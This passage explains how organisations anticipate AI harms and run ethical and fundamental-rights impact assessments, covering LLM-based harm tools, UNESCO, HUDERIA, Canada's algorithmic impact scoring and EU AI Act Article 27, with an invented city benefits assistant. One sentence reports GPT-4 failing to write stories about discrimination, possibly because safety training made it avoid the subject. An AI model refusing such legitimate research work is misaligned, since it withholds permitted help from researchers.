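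In the news study, Kieslich and colleagues asked the writers whether a legal duty to label AI-generated content would change their stories, rather than asking for a rewrite. In each group, between 34 and 44 per cent thought the duty would be highly effective. Content creators were the most sceptical, with 29 per cent expecting no effect, compared with 15 per cent of news consumers. Some writers said readers would stop noticing the labels, as smokers do with the warnings on cigarette packs. Others pointed out that people who spread fake news on purpose would not label it.

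In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to write three stories for each of the 50 harms from the news study, all set in the United States in 2029. They then gave it the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act and told it to rewrite each story as if the rules were in force. They discarded 11 harms that GPT-4 had failed to depict properly, which left 117 pairs of stories for 234 people to rate on five-point scales.

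Average severity was 3.66 before the rules and fell by 0.38 after them. Harms to workers and people's autonomy became noticeably milder, while the ratings for education, security and social cohesion did not change significantly.

These figures measure how much better the stories became, and GPT-4 decided how well the law worked in them. In one rewritten story, a fake political scandal carries an "AI-generated" tag and the public listens to the fact-checkers, which many of the human writers had doubted would happen. The researchers say they measured perceived effects, and they recommend the method for choosing which policies to test properly. It would be safer for the city to let caseworkers and tenants write the second version, since they know what tends to go wrong with provisional payments.

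### Software that suggests harms

Recruiting a hundred writers takes time that a small company may not have, so several research teams have built tools that developers can use at their desks. Two earlier ones are AHA! ("Anticipating Harms of AI") and Farsight. With AHA!, the user describes where a system will operate and how it might go wrong, and a language model generates examples of harm for each kind of person affected. While a developer is drafting the prompt for an AI application, Farsight retrieves reports of past incidents that resemble the prompt. It also suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit.

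Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, start from technical flaws. Their framework covers five kinds of bias, which can arise when:

- the data leave out part of the population
- a poor proxy stands in for what the designers want to measure
- the model's design makes it err more often for some groups
- the test cases don't resemble the real users
- people use the system in a setting it was not built for

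For each field of use, the team identifies the people involved and writes a vignette, a very short scenario that illustrates one bias. Human participants and a language model then judge which harms could follow, using an existing classification that ranges from lost opportunities to damage to society. The answers go into an "ethical matrix", a table that links each bias to the harms expected for each group of people.

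Tantalaki and colleagues tried this on medical diagnosis and hiring, and found that the expected harms varied with the bias and the setting. They measured which harms people find plausible, but did not test whether those harms later occurred. The method is useful in practice because it links each harm to a decision that somebody can change. In the city's case, the errors that officials happened to find serve as a poor proxy for all the errors that applicants made. An engineer can act on that more easily than on a general warning of unfairness.

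### Learning from past incidents

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC collect reports of harm and controversy involving AI. An assessor can search them for similar products, but it is hard to know which failures would carry over to the new product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool for this problem, built using 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products.

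The user describes a product, and GPT-4o classifies it by eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. RiskLens then gives every incident a relevance score:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they don't, and s is the similarity of their descriptions. The β weights and the constant b come from training, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. A shared type of technology has more than twice the weight of a shared way of interacting with the user. The tool shows the five highest-scoring incidents. For each, a language model writes a scenario of how something similar could happen with the new product, and the tool adds possible safeguards and ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency. Users can correct the ratings.

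RiskLens can match a system with incidents from a different field. For a digital wallet, it selected an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations and account details. A search based only on text similarity returned a dispute about an image generator's training data.

Tang and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on 50 products, and GPT-4o rated the RiskLens suggestion better in 86.2 per cent of 246 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had also trained the tool on GPT-4o's relevance ratings. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o 86 per cent of the time, which supports the result, though less than an independent check would.

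In the user study, 21 people with AI experience, including graduate students and researchers, drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, then revised it after using RiskLens. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 scales, such as completeness and confidence, and reported that they had considered a broader range of risks. One participant said that an early judgement had been "just like a gut feeling" until the incident reports gave reasons for it. But the study had no control group and no independent raters, so the higher ratings may reflect the extra time participants spent on their plans rather than the software.

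The participants also named things that the tool left out, such as vulnerable groups, local law and existing safeguards. The researchers added 13 features in response, and the new version won 91.4 per cent of its comparisons, up from 86.2 per cent. But they also changed the judging criteria, so the new features may not explain the rise.

The user study is therefore evidence that people believe they have more and better ideas after using RiskLens. The researchers also tested the tool on products from after October 2024, and it won 85.3 per cent of the comparisons. This showed that the tool could still find relevant old incidents for new products, but not that those products went on to cause similar harm. Someone could test that more directly with the same data by giving the tool only the incidents up to October 2024, recording the harms it suggests for products of that time, and looking for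 them among the 1,688 incidents added since. Even then, a harm that a developer had prevented would count as a false alarm.

Such a test would still miss harms like the one in Marta's story, because an incident reaches a database only if somebody notices the harm and connects it to an AI system. The porter thinks the flat was already taken, and Marta doesn't know that the assistant exists.

### Familiar harms, generic harms and long lists

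One objection to scenario writing is that people repeat what they have read in the news. There is good evidence for this. All three groups in the news study wrote about disinformation and lost jobs, which Kieslich and colleagues put down partly to public debate. Nobody mentioned the environmental cost of AI, although experts often do. (The instructions had pointed the writers towards the media, which may have contributed.)

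Harms reported in the news can be real, but the city doesn't need to pay a hundred people to learn about them. A better reason to pay the writers is that they added detail from their own lives. Content creators described the pressure to use a tool they distrusted because their competitors were using it, which earlier expert lists had hardly covered. It seems sensible to recruit people for what they have experienced, and to ask experts separately about harms those people aren't in a position to see.

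Language models have a similar weakness. When GPT-4 was asked for ten stories about well-being in general, nine involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. It also failed to produce usable stories about discrimination, possibly because its safety training made it avoid the subject. That would be a serious gap for a benefits office. GPT-4 did much better when it was given a specific harm to write about, managing 39 of the 50. But people had already identified those harms, so its stories illustrated the list without adding to it. These results date from early 2024, and today's much stronger models may cover a wider range of harms. A city can easily check this by comparing a model's list of harms with one from its own tenants.

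The complaint that a long list gives no priorities is the easiest to answer, at least in part. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, rank combinations of safeguards with a formula:

F = αM − βC + γD

M is how much severity and reach fall when a language model rewrites the stories with the safeguards in place. Both are rated by a model that the researchers had aligned with the public's ratings. C is the cost, which the researchers estimated themselves, and D is ordinary people's support for the safeguards. The weights α, β and γ express how much each matters to the decision-maker.

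The 31 possible safeguards against political manipulation alone can form more than two billion combinations. The researchers searched these with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly recombines and varies the best candidates found so far. With equal weights, the algorithm chose a few cheap and popular measures. With more weight on harm reduction, it chose many more measures of different kinds. The formula can't determine which weights are right, but a council can use it to see what its members disagree about. An impact assessment would also rank the harms themselves by severity and likelihood.

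A list can be useful even without a full ranking if the organisation is still choosing what to build. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) presents an approach intended to let teams compare 10 to 20 ideas for AI products in two hours, weighing ethical risks alongside cost, feasibility and benefit. The professionals who tried it were open to considering ethics that early. The city could compare the assistant with a better application form that asks for every payslip at the start. The form might prevent fewer errors than the assistant would find, but it would not show Marta a series of late rent payments from which she could draw conclusions.

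## Ethical impact assessment: from affected people to safeguards

Once the city has a list of possible harms, somebody has to decide which ones to prevent, how to do it, and who will be responsible. An ethical impact assessment is a structured procedure for making those decisions. Published versions differ in detail, but an assessor usually has to:

1. decide whether the system needs an assessment at all
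2. describe the system and the setting in which people will use it
3. ask whether AI is a proportionate way to reach the goal
4. identify the people it affects and consult them
5. list the impacts, good and bad
6. rank the harms
7. choose measures against the serious ones
8. record the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those measures in place
9. assign each measure to a named person
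10. review the result, and repeat the assessment when the system or its use changes

Assessors often have to return to earlier steps. For example, if tenants describe a serious harm that no measure would prevent, the city should ask again whether it needs the assistant.

### From Wright's questions to a European procedure

David Wright, of the British consultancy Trilateral Research, proposed an early form of ethical impact assessment for information technology in 2011. He took four principles from medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and added privacy and data protection. Under each heading he wrote questions for developers and policymakers to discuss with the people concerned.

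Wright later worked on SATORI, an EU-funded project that ran from January 2014 to September 2017 with 17 partners from 13 European countries, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Report Summary 3*. He co-wrote *A reasoned proposal for ethical impact assessment* (Brey, Reijers and colleagues, 2016), which set out the project's approach. In 2017 the European standards body CEN published *Ethics assessment for research and innovation*, a procedure that grew out of SATORI's research. It is a workshop agreement, so interested parties approved the text, but it is not an official standard.

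CEN's procedure starts with nine questions about a research project, such as whether its results could damage social justice or lend themselves to misuse. Each question gets a score from 1 to 5, and the scores determine the size of the assessment. A small assessment needs a part-time assistant doing mostly desk work, while a large one needs a senior researcher or outside consultant working full-time and consulting many groups. CEN suggests spending 1 to 10 per cent of the project's budget on the assessment. If the first questions turn up no ethical issues, an independent body should check that conclusion. This is sensible because a project's own staff have a reason not to find any.

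The scoring is less convincing. A single number covers likelihood "and/or" severity, so a 3 could mean a minor harm that is likely or a severe one that is unlikely. The size also depends on how many ethically significant uses the project has. A project with one such use, scored 5, is too serious for the small category but has too few uses for the large one. The housing-benefit assistant could easily be in that position.

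### UNESCO's scoping questions

In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which lists ethical impact assessment first among its eleven policy areas. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is the questionnaire that goes with it. UNESCO wrote it mainly for officials who buy AI systems, though developers can use it too.

The first part determines whether the project should go ahead to a full assessment. Officials describe the system, its purpose and its users, and state whether people can opt out of its output or challenge it. They name whoever has the final say and plan whom to consult. UNESCO rules out social scoring and mass surveillance. A person must make the final decision when its effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. The assistant formally meets this requirement because a caseworker decides whether to check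 an application, but a later question about over-reliance matters more here, since a caseworker who follows every recommendation provides very little protection.

Officials must also explain why they prefer AI to a method without algorithms, and why they need this kind of AI rather than something simpler. For the city, the obvious alternative is the better application form that asks for every payslip at the start.

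The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, includes similar "zero questions", in particular what risk the AI would add to the existing process. This comparison can change how harmful a system appears. Suppose that caseworkers choosing by hand find an error in 900 of their 2,000 checks. (This number and all those below about the city are invented.) Then 1,100 households already wait needlessly each year, and the assistant would reduce that to 800. The city would still have to find out whether the 800 are the same kind of people as the 1,100.

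### Who answers when a public body buys the system

The city didn't build the assistant, so its officials can't answer every question. UNESCO gives two examples of how to divide the work. In the first, the buyer has no data of its own for the system and doesn't yet know exactly what it will look like. The buyer can describe the project, justify the use of AI and name the people in charge. It sends most other questions to the bidders or leaves them until it has chosen one. In the second example, the buyer owns the data and has already consulted the people concerned, so it can also complete the section on consultation, most of the section on privacy and part of the one on data quality.

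The city owns the old applications and knows who can open them, but only the company knows which other models the assistant depends on and how it tested the assistant for bias. The city could ask about both in its invitation to bid and use the answers to choose a supplier, as UNESCO suggests. Bidders have a reason to give flattering answers, so the city should ask for the test results behind them and write the important promises into the contract.

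### How to fill in the impact tables

The second part of the questionnaire has seven sections: safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and public awareness of AI. In each, officials first describe the safeguards they have. Under fairness, for instance, they report whether anyone has tested the system on different groups and whether its accuracy differed. They then fill in one table of possible benefits and another of possible harms.

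UNESCO asks for both because good safeguards don't guarantee good results. The company could test its data carefully and still sell a product that delays people it shouldn't. The assessment has no section for late payments, so the city would probably record one under fairness, which includes a question about whether the affected population is particularly marginalised.

An annex explains how to rate each harm. Severity has three parts. The first is gravity, which ranges from "moderate/minor" through "serious" and "critical" to "catastrophic". A serious harm temporarily degrades someone's dignity or well-being, while a critical one does so significantly and for a long time. The second is scope, meaning who suffers the harm and for how long. The third is remediability, or how far people can return to their earlier situation. Officials rate likelihood separately, from low to very high, and justify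 every rating in writing.

UNESCO divides the affected parties into primary, secondary and unexpected. Applicants are primary, and their children and landlords are secondary. The porter who lost a flat because of other people's late rent is an unexpected party, a category UNESCO recommends using to brainstorm extreme or less likely cases.

Here is one full row for the city, set out vertically:

| Part of the row | The city's entry |
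|---|---|
| Affected group | Tenants with correct applications who are already behind with the rent; indirectly, their children and landlords |
| Impact | A needless check delays the first payment by three weeks, and the household loses its home |
| Severity | Critical |
| Scale | Four of the 800 households that wait needlessly in a year |
| Reversibility | Low: the family may find another home, but with debts and a record of eviction |
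| Likelihood | 0.5 per cent for each household that waits; 98 per cent that it happens to at least one |
| Measure | The city pays the rent provisionally within seven days of opening a check; the head of the benefits office is responsible |
| Residual risk | About one household a year, mainly among tenants with no written tenancy agreement, who can't receive a provisional payment |

The two figures for likelihood describe the same risk. If each of 800 households has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing its home, and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 98 per cent (1 − 0.995^800). An official could therefore tick "low" for a single household or "very high" for the whole year. UNESCO defines likelihood as the probability that the impact will occur, which could mean either figure, so the city should record both.

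In UNESCO's table, officials record how far the existing safeguards reduce the harm and what else the organisation will do. They must also describe the cases that would justify stopping the system immediately, and those that would call for an investigation and redress. The table has no column called residual risk, but writing down the remaining risk is useful because someone then has to accept it openly. Even with provisional payments, the chance that at least one household loses its home in a given year would still be about 63 per cent.

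The provisional payments would protect tenants even if the city kept choosing applications by hand, so it should not count that protection as a reason to buy the assistant.

### How multiplication can hide a rare, irreversible harm

Organisations often reduce a row like this to one number by multiplying severity by likelihood. Suppose the city converts UNESCO's labels into scores from 1 to 4. Losing a home is critical but unlikely for any one household, so it scores 3 × 1 = 3. Having to send in the same payslip twice is a minor nuisance but almost certain, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4, and the city would deal with it before the risk of people losing their homes.

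The labels only put harms in order. A critical harm isn't necessarily three times as bad as a minor one, so the ranking depends on the numbers chosen for the labels. If the city had scored gravity as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, losing a home would have come out far ahead. The calculation also drops reversibility, although it is the main reason to worry about an eviction.

Multiplying severity by probability works well when both can be measured, as when an insurer multiplies the cost of a fire by its probability, but this is seldom possible for harm to people's rights. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the severity of harm to fundamental rights is hard to measure, partly because courts may consider how the affected person perceives the harm. The European Commission stated that it could not express the effect on fundamental rights in money.

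Assessors can avoid this problem in several ways. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) assesses each right separately with a matrix, a table of severity against likelihood. He rates both in words and rejects numerical values. The city could then decide in advance that a critical harm with low reversibility always ranks as high risk, however unlikely it is. A matrix that uses words can still contain unexplained choices, though. Mantelero criticises the one in an early proposal for HUDERIA because it rates most cells as either low risk or high and very high risk, with few in between, and doesn't explain why.

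Another approach is to rank harms by severity first. UNESCO, following the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, gives priority to the most severe harms and to those that a delay would make impossible to repair. The Danish Institute for Human Rights has assessors judge severity without considering probability. Likelihood can then help to decide between harms of similar severity. This approach needs some minimum standard of plausibility, because otherwise assessors can fill the top of the list with disasters that will never happen.

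A third option is a rule that no score can override. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI systems* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2022), the early HUDERIA proposal, attached the instruction "STOP" to certain answers. For example, if a system makes predictions about individuals and the people affected will not receive a plain explanation of the output, or the project team is unsure whether they will, the team should go no further until it has solved this. The housing-benefit assistant gives no reasons for its scores, so this rule would have stopped it. The version that governments approved leaves such thresholds to the authorities or project teams, but suggests that they take account of grave harms to a few people as well as mild harms to many.

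Whichever method they use, assessors have to weigh the harm against the purpose of the system. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes this a separate balancing test, done after the risk is estimated. This order keeps assessors from rating an eviction as less severe because the city will save money.

### Choosing measures

The Council of Europe's mitigation hierarchy ranks measures in this order: avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate. To avoid the harm, the city could check tenants who are behind with the rent after the first payment instead of before it. Provisional payments would mitigate the harm. If a household fell into arrears anyway, the city could restore its position by paying the landlord's late fee and confirming in writing that the tenant was not at fault. Compensation is for cases where nothing else is possible or effective.

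The city chose the second option in its row, and the assessment should record why it rejected the first. The city might worry that applicants would claim to be in arrears to avoid a check. That may be a good reason, but a tenant adviser should have the chance to question it.

### What HUDERIA and ISO/IEC 42005 add

UNESCO offers a form to fill in, while HUDERIA is closer to a method for deciding how much assessment a system needs. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* web page, its Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the first supporting materials in February 2026. Neither is legally binding. An assessor looks for risk factors in a system's purpose, its design and how people will use it, then sorts systems so that harmless ones can leave the process early.

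HUDERIA is also better at showing how harm builds up. Assessors consider the system together with others that have similar effects. In the city, a private landlord might use software that rejects tenants with a history of late rent, which would make each delay by the benefits office more harmful. Assessors also look at exposure, the proportion of a group that suffers the harm. Suppose 1,000 of the city's applicants have several employers and 200 of them wait needlessly, compared with 600 of the other 19,000. Most of the people delayed have one employer or none, but the rate is 20 per cent among applicants with several employers and about 3 per cent among the rest.

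ISO/IEC 42005, the international guidance published in 2025, focuses more on the organisation. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who does it, who approves it, and how to set thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses. It treats system failures and foreseeable misuse separately from the system's benefits and harms. For the city, that would mean one entry for blurred payslips that the assistant misreads and another for a fraud department that starts using the scores. An annex shows how to align the assessment with others, which could save the city from repeating answers in its privacy assessment. The text costs 181 Swiss francs, whereas UNESCO and the Council of Europe publish theirs for free.

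Reports of how these tools were used in 2025 and 2026 mostly cover training and feedback. The Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* page describes a hands-on course in Strasbourg for officials, lawyers, technologists and civil society groups, and a two-day meeting at which 20 to 25 technical experts would comment on how practical HUDERIA is. To find out whether the tools prevent harm, researchers would need completed assessments and records of what later happened to the people named in them.

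### Token consultation

Critics of impact assessment often say that organisations consult for show, presenting the product to a few charities after signing the contract and filing the attendance list as proof of engagement. The existing tools make this fairly easy. HUDERIA lets the organisation decide whether to consult at all, and its detailed guidance on choosing groups and methods was still unfinished when the Council of Europe printed the methodology in April 2026. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) notes that earlier tools for anticipating the impact of AI mainly support experts and do little for members of the public who want to judge it.

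Mantelero considers the assessment of fundamental rights necessarily expert-based, and a tenant can't be expected to know whether a three-week delay interferes with a legal right. But a lawyer who knows that probably can't say how long local landlords wait before they start eviction proceedings. The city needs to consult both, and the lawyer is usually much easier to find.

UNESCO warns against treating engagement as a "checklist exercise". Teams using its plan answer questions about which groups have the least power to influence the system, how much their views will affect the outcome, and how the organisation will ensure that those views count. UNESCO and the Council of Europe want team members to consider how their own background limits what they notice. If nobody on the city's team has ever claimed housing benefit, the team should find someone who has, because only recording the gap would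 be another token exercise.

Timing probably matters most. Tenants can still argue for a better form instead of the assistant before the city invites bids, but once it signs a contract they can only ask for small changes. The city should tell them at the start which decisions are open, such as the deadline for provisional payments, and which are not. It should pay them for their time and meet them at advice centres, with interpreters and without paperwork, because some of the people it most needs to hear from could not read the form and so never applied.

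The city should then publish each request with its answer. If tenants ask for provisional payments within five days and the city insists on seven, it has to give a reason that the tenants can dispute. UNESCO encourages governments to publish the whole assessment, while CEN's procedure keeps the review of the assessment plan confidential. Publication makes it much easier to tell whether a consultation was genuine, because outsiders can compare what people asked for with what changed.

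None of this gives tenants any power over the final decision. To address this objection, a council could let tenants' representatives suspend the assistant when one of the agreed stopping conditions is met, for example when a household with a correct application loses its home during a check.

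## Impact assessments required by law: duties, scores and results

UNESCO's questionnaire is voluntary, so a city can stop partway through if the answers reveal problems. Some governments require an assessment by law. Canada's federal departments have had to complete one for new automated decision systems since 2020, and many public bodies in the EU will have to do so from December 2027. The Canadian assessment produces a score that determines which safeguards a department must adopt, while in the EU the deployer describes the risks in writing and sends the description to a regulator.

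### How Canada's score works

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an online questionnaire about systems that help the government make administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit. Federal departments must complete it at the start of the design phase and again before putting the system into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this duty also covers software that only assists an officer who makes the final decision. The housing-benefit assistant would therefore need an assessment if a federal department used it. Cities have no such duty, but the government lets anyone reuse the questionnaire, so suppose the invented city borrows it.

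According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, the tool has 65 questions about risk, and the points for the answers add up to the raw impact score.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

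Another 41 questions are about mitigation and carry up to 77 points. Consultation accounts for 10 of these, and measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy account for the other 67. A mitigation score below 80 per cent of the maximum has no effect. At 80 per cent or more, the department deducts 15 per cent from the raw score:

current score = raw impact score × 0.85

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches duties to each level. These are the main ones in the 2023 version, which the government has since revised:

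| Level | Score | Expert review | Notice to the public | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | May be automatic | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | May be automatic | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and a published description of the system | A person must make it | Deputy head of the department |
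| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and a published description of the system | A person must make it | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Training requirements also rise with the level. At every level, departments must test the data and the model for unintended bias, monitor the results, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision.

Suppose the city's answers give the assistant a raw score of 90 and earn 62 mitigation points. The raw score is 53 per cent of 169, which puts the assistant at Level III. But the mitigation points are just over 80 per cent of the maximum, so a deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the assistant drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed at Level III. At Level II, the city no longer needs a senior official's approval, and a person no longer has to make the final decision.

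Giving a careful department lighter duties is reasonable, but here the city no longer has the duty that tenants would probably value most. But the deduction changes a system's level only if the raw score is near a boundary. It can move a system from Level III to Level II if the raw score is below about 59 per cent, and from Level IV to Level III if it is below about 88 per cent. A system with a raw score above about 88 per cent stays at Level IV no matter how well the department manages it.

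The weights are a bigger problem, because data questions carry slightly more points than questions about the impact on people. A system that scored the full 52 points for impact and nothing elsewhere would reach only 31 per cent, which is Level II, "moderate impact". Any real system would score some points elsewhere, but a department can still record very serious effects on people without reaching the higher levels.

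The instructions also tell a department that doesn't know an answer to choose the option with the fewest points. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for the risk questions, not knowing an answer lowers the risk score. If the city hasn't checked whether delays leave tenants with lasting debts, its assistant will appear safer than if it had checked and found that they do.

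Mantelero's ratings in words avoid adding up points. He recommends them again in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), an advice note for EU-funded researchers that is not official EU guidance. As Rijo reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026), this version has four levels and doesn't average across rights, so a low risk to privacy can't cancel out a high risk of losing a home. The drawback is that, unlike the Canadian score, ratings in words don't automatically lead to a set of duties.

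### What one department wrote

Canadian departments must publish their final assessments, so outsiders can see how officials answer the questions. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model for employment insurance, a benefit that mainly supports people who have lost their jobs. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. This has created about 300,000 tasks a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model analyses old claims and predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases and direct its officers to the others.

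The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire. The model scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. Questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information, accounted for 18 of those points. The department answered "little to no impact" to five questions about effects on rights, on equality and dignity, on health, on economic interests and on the environment, and each answer added one point.

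The department gave too little support for its answer on economic interests. It said that the model correctly identifies unchanged claims "at a rate of 90%", and that the worst case is a person who is owed more money but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. It did not estimate how often that would happen or how much the person would lose.

Even the 90 per cent figure is ambiguous. It could mean that 90 per cent of the claims marked "no change" are unchanged. In that case, closing 100,000 of them would include 10,000 mistakes, and some of those claimants would be owed money. Or it could mean that the model finds 90 per cent of the claims that really are unchanged, which would leave the number of underpaid people unknown.

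Six of the answers consist of the same paragraph about reducing the backlog. The department used it to explain why the effects on people's rights would be small and why the effects of a decision would be brief and reversible, although a shorter queue doesn't affect either. It said in one place that the system connects to other IT systems, and in another that the system is closed and has no such connections. It answered no when asked if its clients were particularly vulnerable.

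Some of the safeguards are sensible. Officers check a random sample of the claims that the model predicts will stay the same, and they do the recalculation if a claimant asks about it. But the department didn't consult anyone outside the federal government, and at Level I it doesn't have to tell claimants that a model has sorted their files. People who don't know that a recalculation was due have little reason to ask for one. The model may still do more good than harm, since it frees officers to help claimants who are owed money, but the published answers don't contain the figures needed to judge that.

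### Who must carry out an assessment in the EU

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page explains who must do one and what it must contain. Public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, must assess any system they use from Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those for critical infrastructure. Banks and insurers must also do so if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

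Other private companies have no such duty. For instance, Annex III includes software that sorts job applications, but an ordinary employer can use it without a fundamental rights impact assessment.

The housing-benefit assistant would very probably be covered, because Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. Systems that only do preparatory work for a caseworker can be exempt from the high-risk category, but the software company probably could not rely on that exception. It never applies to a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their jobs and earnings looks very much like profiling.

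The deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those people, given what the provider has disclosed
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain

The city could reuse much of the work it did for UNESCO's questionnaire. The row on tenants who lose their homes belongs under the risks of harm, and the provisional payments under the response. But Article 27 doesn't require the city to consult tenants or to explain why it needs AI, so the city would never have to compare the assistant with a better application form. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's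 limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards".

The deployer must carry out the assessment before first using the system and update the information if something changes. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. A second city could save a lot of work this way, but it would need to check whether its landlords start eviction proceedings sooner than those in the first city.

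The deployer then sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but doesn't have to wait for approval. A deployer that is a public authority must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, so the city's tenants would normally be able to read the summary but might never see the whole assessment.

### When the European duty begins

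The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Article 27 duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This is the new date on which Section 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contains Article 27, applies to Annex III systems. Many guides still give the old date, which was correct when CECU gave it in 2025. The regulation also sets a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which Article 27 doesn't cover. Legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and that many countries had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

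The rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its model went on sale or into use before the starting date. If the company sells the assistant to another city in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, our city could apparently buy it in 2029 and put off the assessment until August 2030. This gives buyers who want to postpone the assessment a reason to choose an older product.

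### Overlap with data protection, and the unfinished template

The city will probably need a data protection impact assessment too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires one when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Both assessments describe the system and the risks to people, so the city would repeat itself. Under the original Article 27, the new assessment had to "complement" the data protection assessment. The 2026 regulation lets deployers refer to or copy the relevant parts of the data protection assessment.

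The forms for data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments are still changing. The European Data Protection Board issued a draft form for data protection assessments in April 2026 (Liebermann, 2026, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*). Some organisations have already combined the two assessments, though a combined form can still be long. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, runs to 64 pages.

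The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees much of the Act, is responsible for the Article 27 form. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the office published a draft on 16 November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027. It also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. The draft's questions follow the list in Article 27, and a draft notice explains who must answer them and when. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission plans to offer as an online tool.

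ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation while the office was developing the template. The two-month period for comments on a complete draft partly meets that request. The trial on real systems may be more useful, because deployers will discover which questions they can't answer.

A city that wants to start sooner can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide has five phases and is written mainly for public authorities. Article 27 does not set a method for rating the risks, so the city could use the matrices in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*.

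Some people worry about the move towards simpler forms. FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, interviewed AI providers, deployers and experts about how they assess risks to rights. Its director, Sirpa Rautio, welcomed simpler rules, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights". Cross-references seem to meet that standard, since they remove duplicate answers and leave the duty intact. The sixteen-month postponement is harder to defend, because it leaves people affected by high-risk systems without the assessment during that time.

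Duties elsewhere are mostly newer or weaker. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to carry out impact assessments for high-impact uses of AI and gave them a year to comply. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, only requires companies that offer high-impact AI to try to assess its effects on people's basic rights.

### Have Canada's assessments made a difference?

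In 2024, a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario published a register of about 300 uses of AI and automation in the Canadian government. By then, departments had published fewer than 20 algorithmic impact assessments. Many of the tools were exempt because they made no decisions about clients, and others because they were older than the rule. But when a system had no published assessment, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was exempt or the department had failed to publish one.

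People who follow the system closely have complained about this for years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* records their requests for better assessments that are easier to find, a public register of systems, stronger oversight, and a study of whether the existing requirements work. A second round of consultation, summarised in the Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, brought 17 written submissions and a call for open data on which institutions comply. Officials left the scoring and the adequacy of the measures for low-impact projects to later reviews, though these two features allowed the employment-insurance model to go ahead with so little scrutiny.

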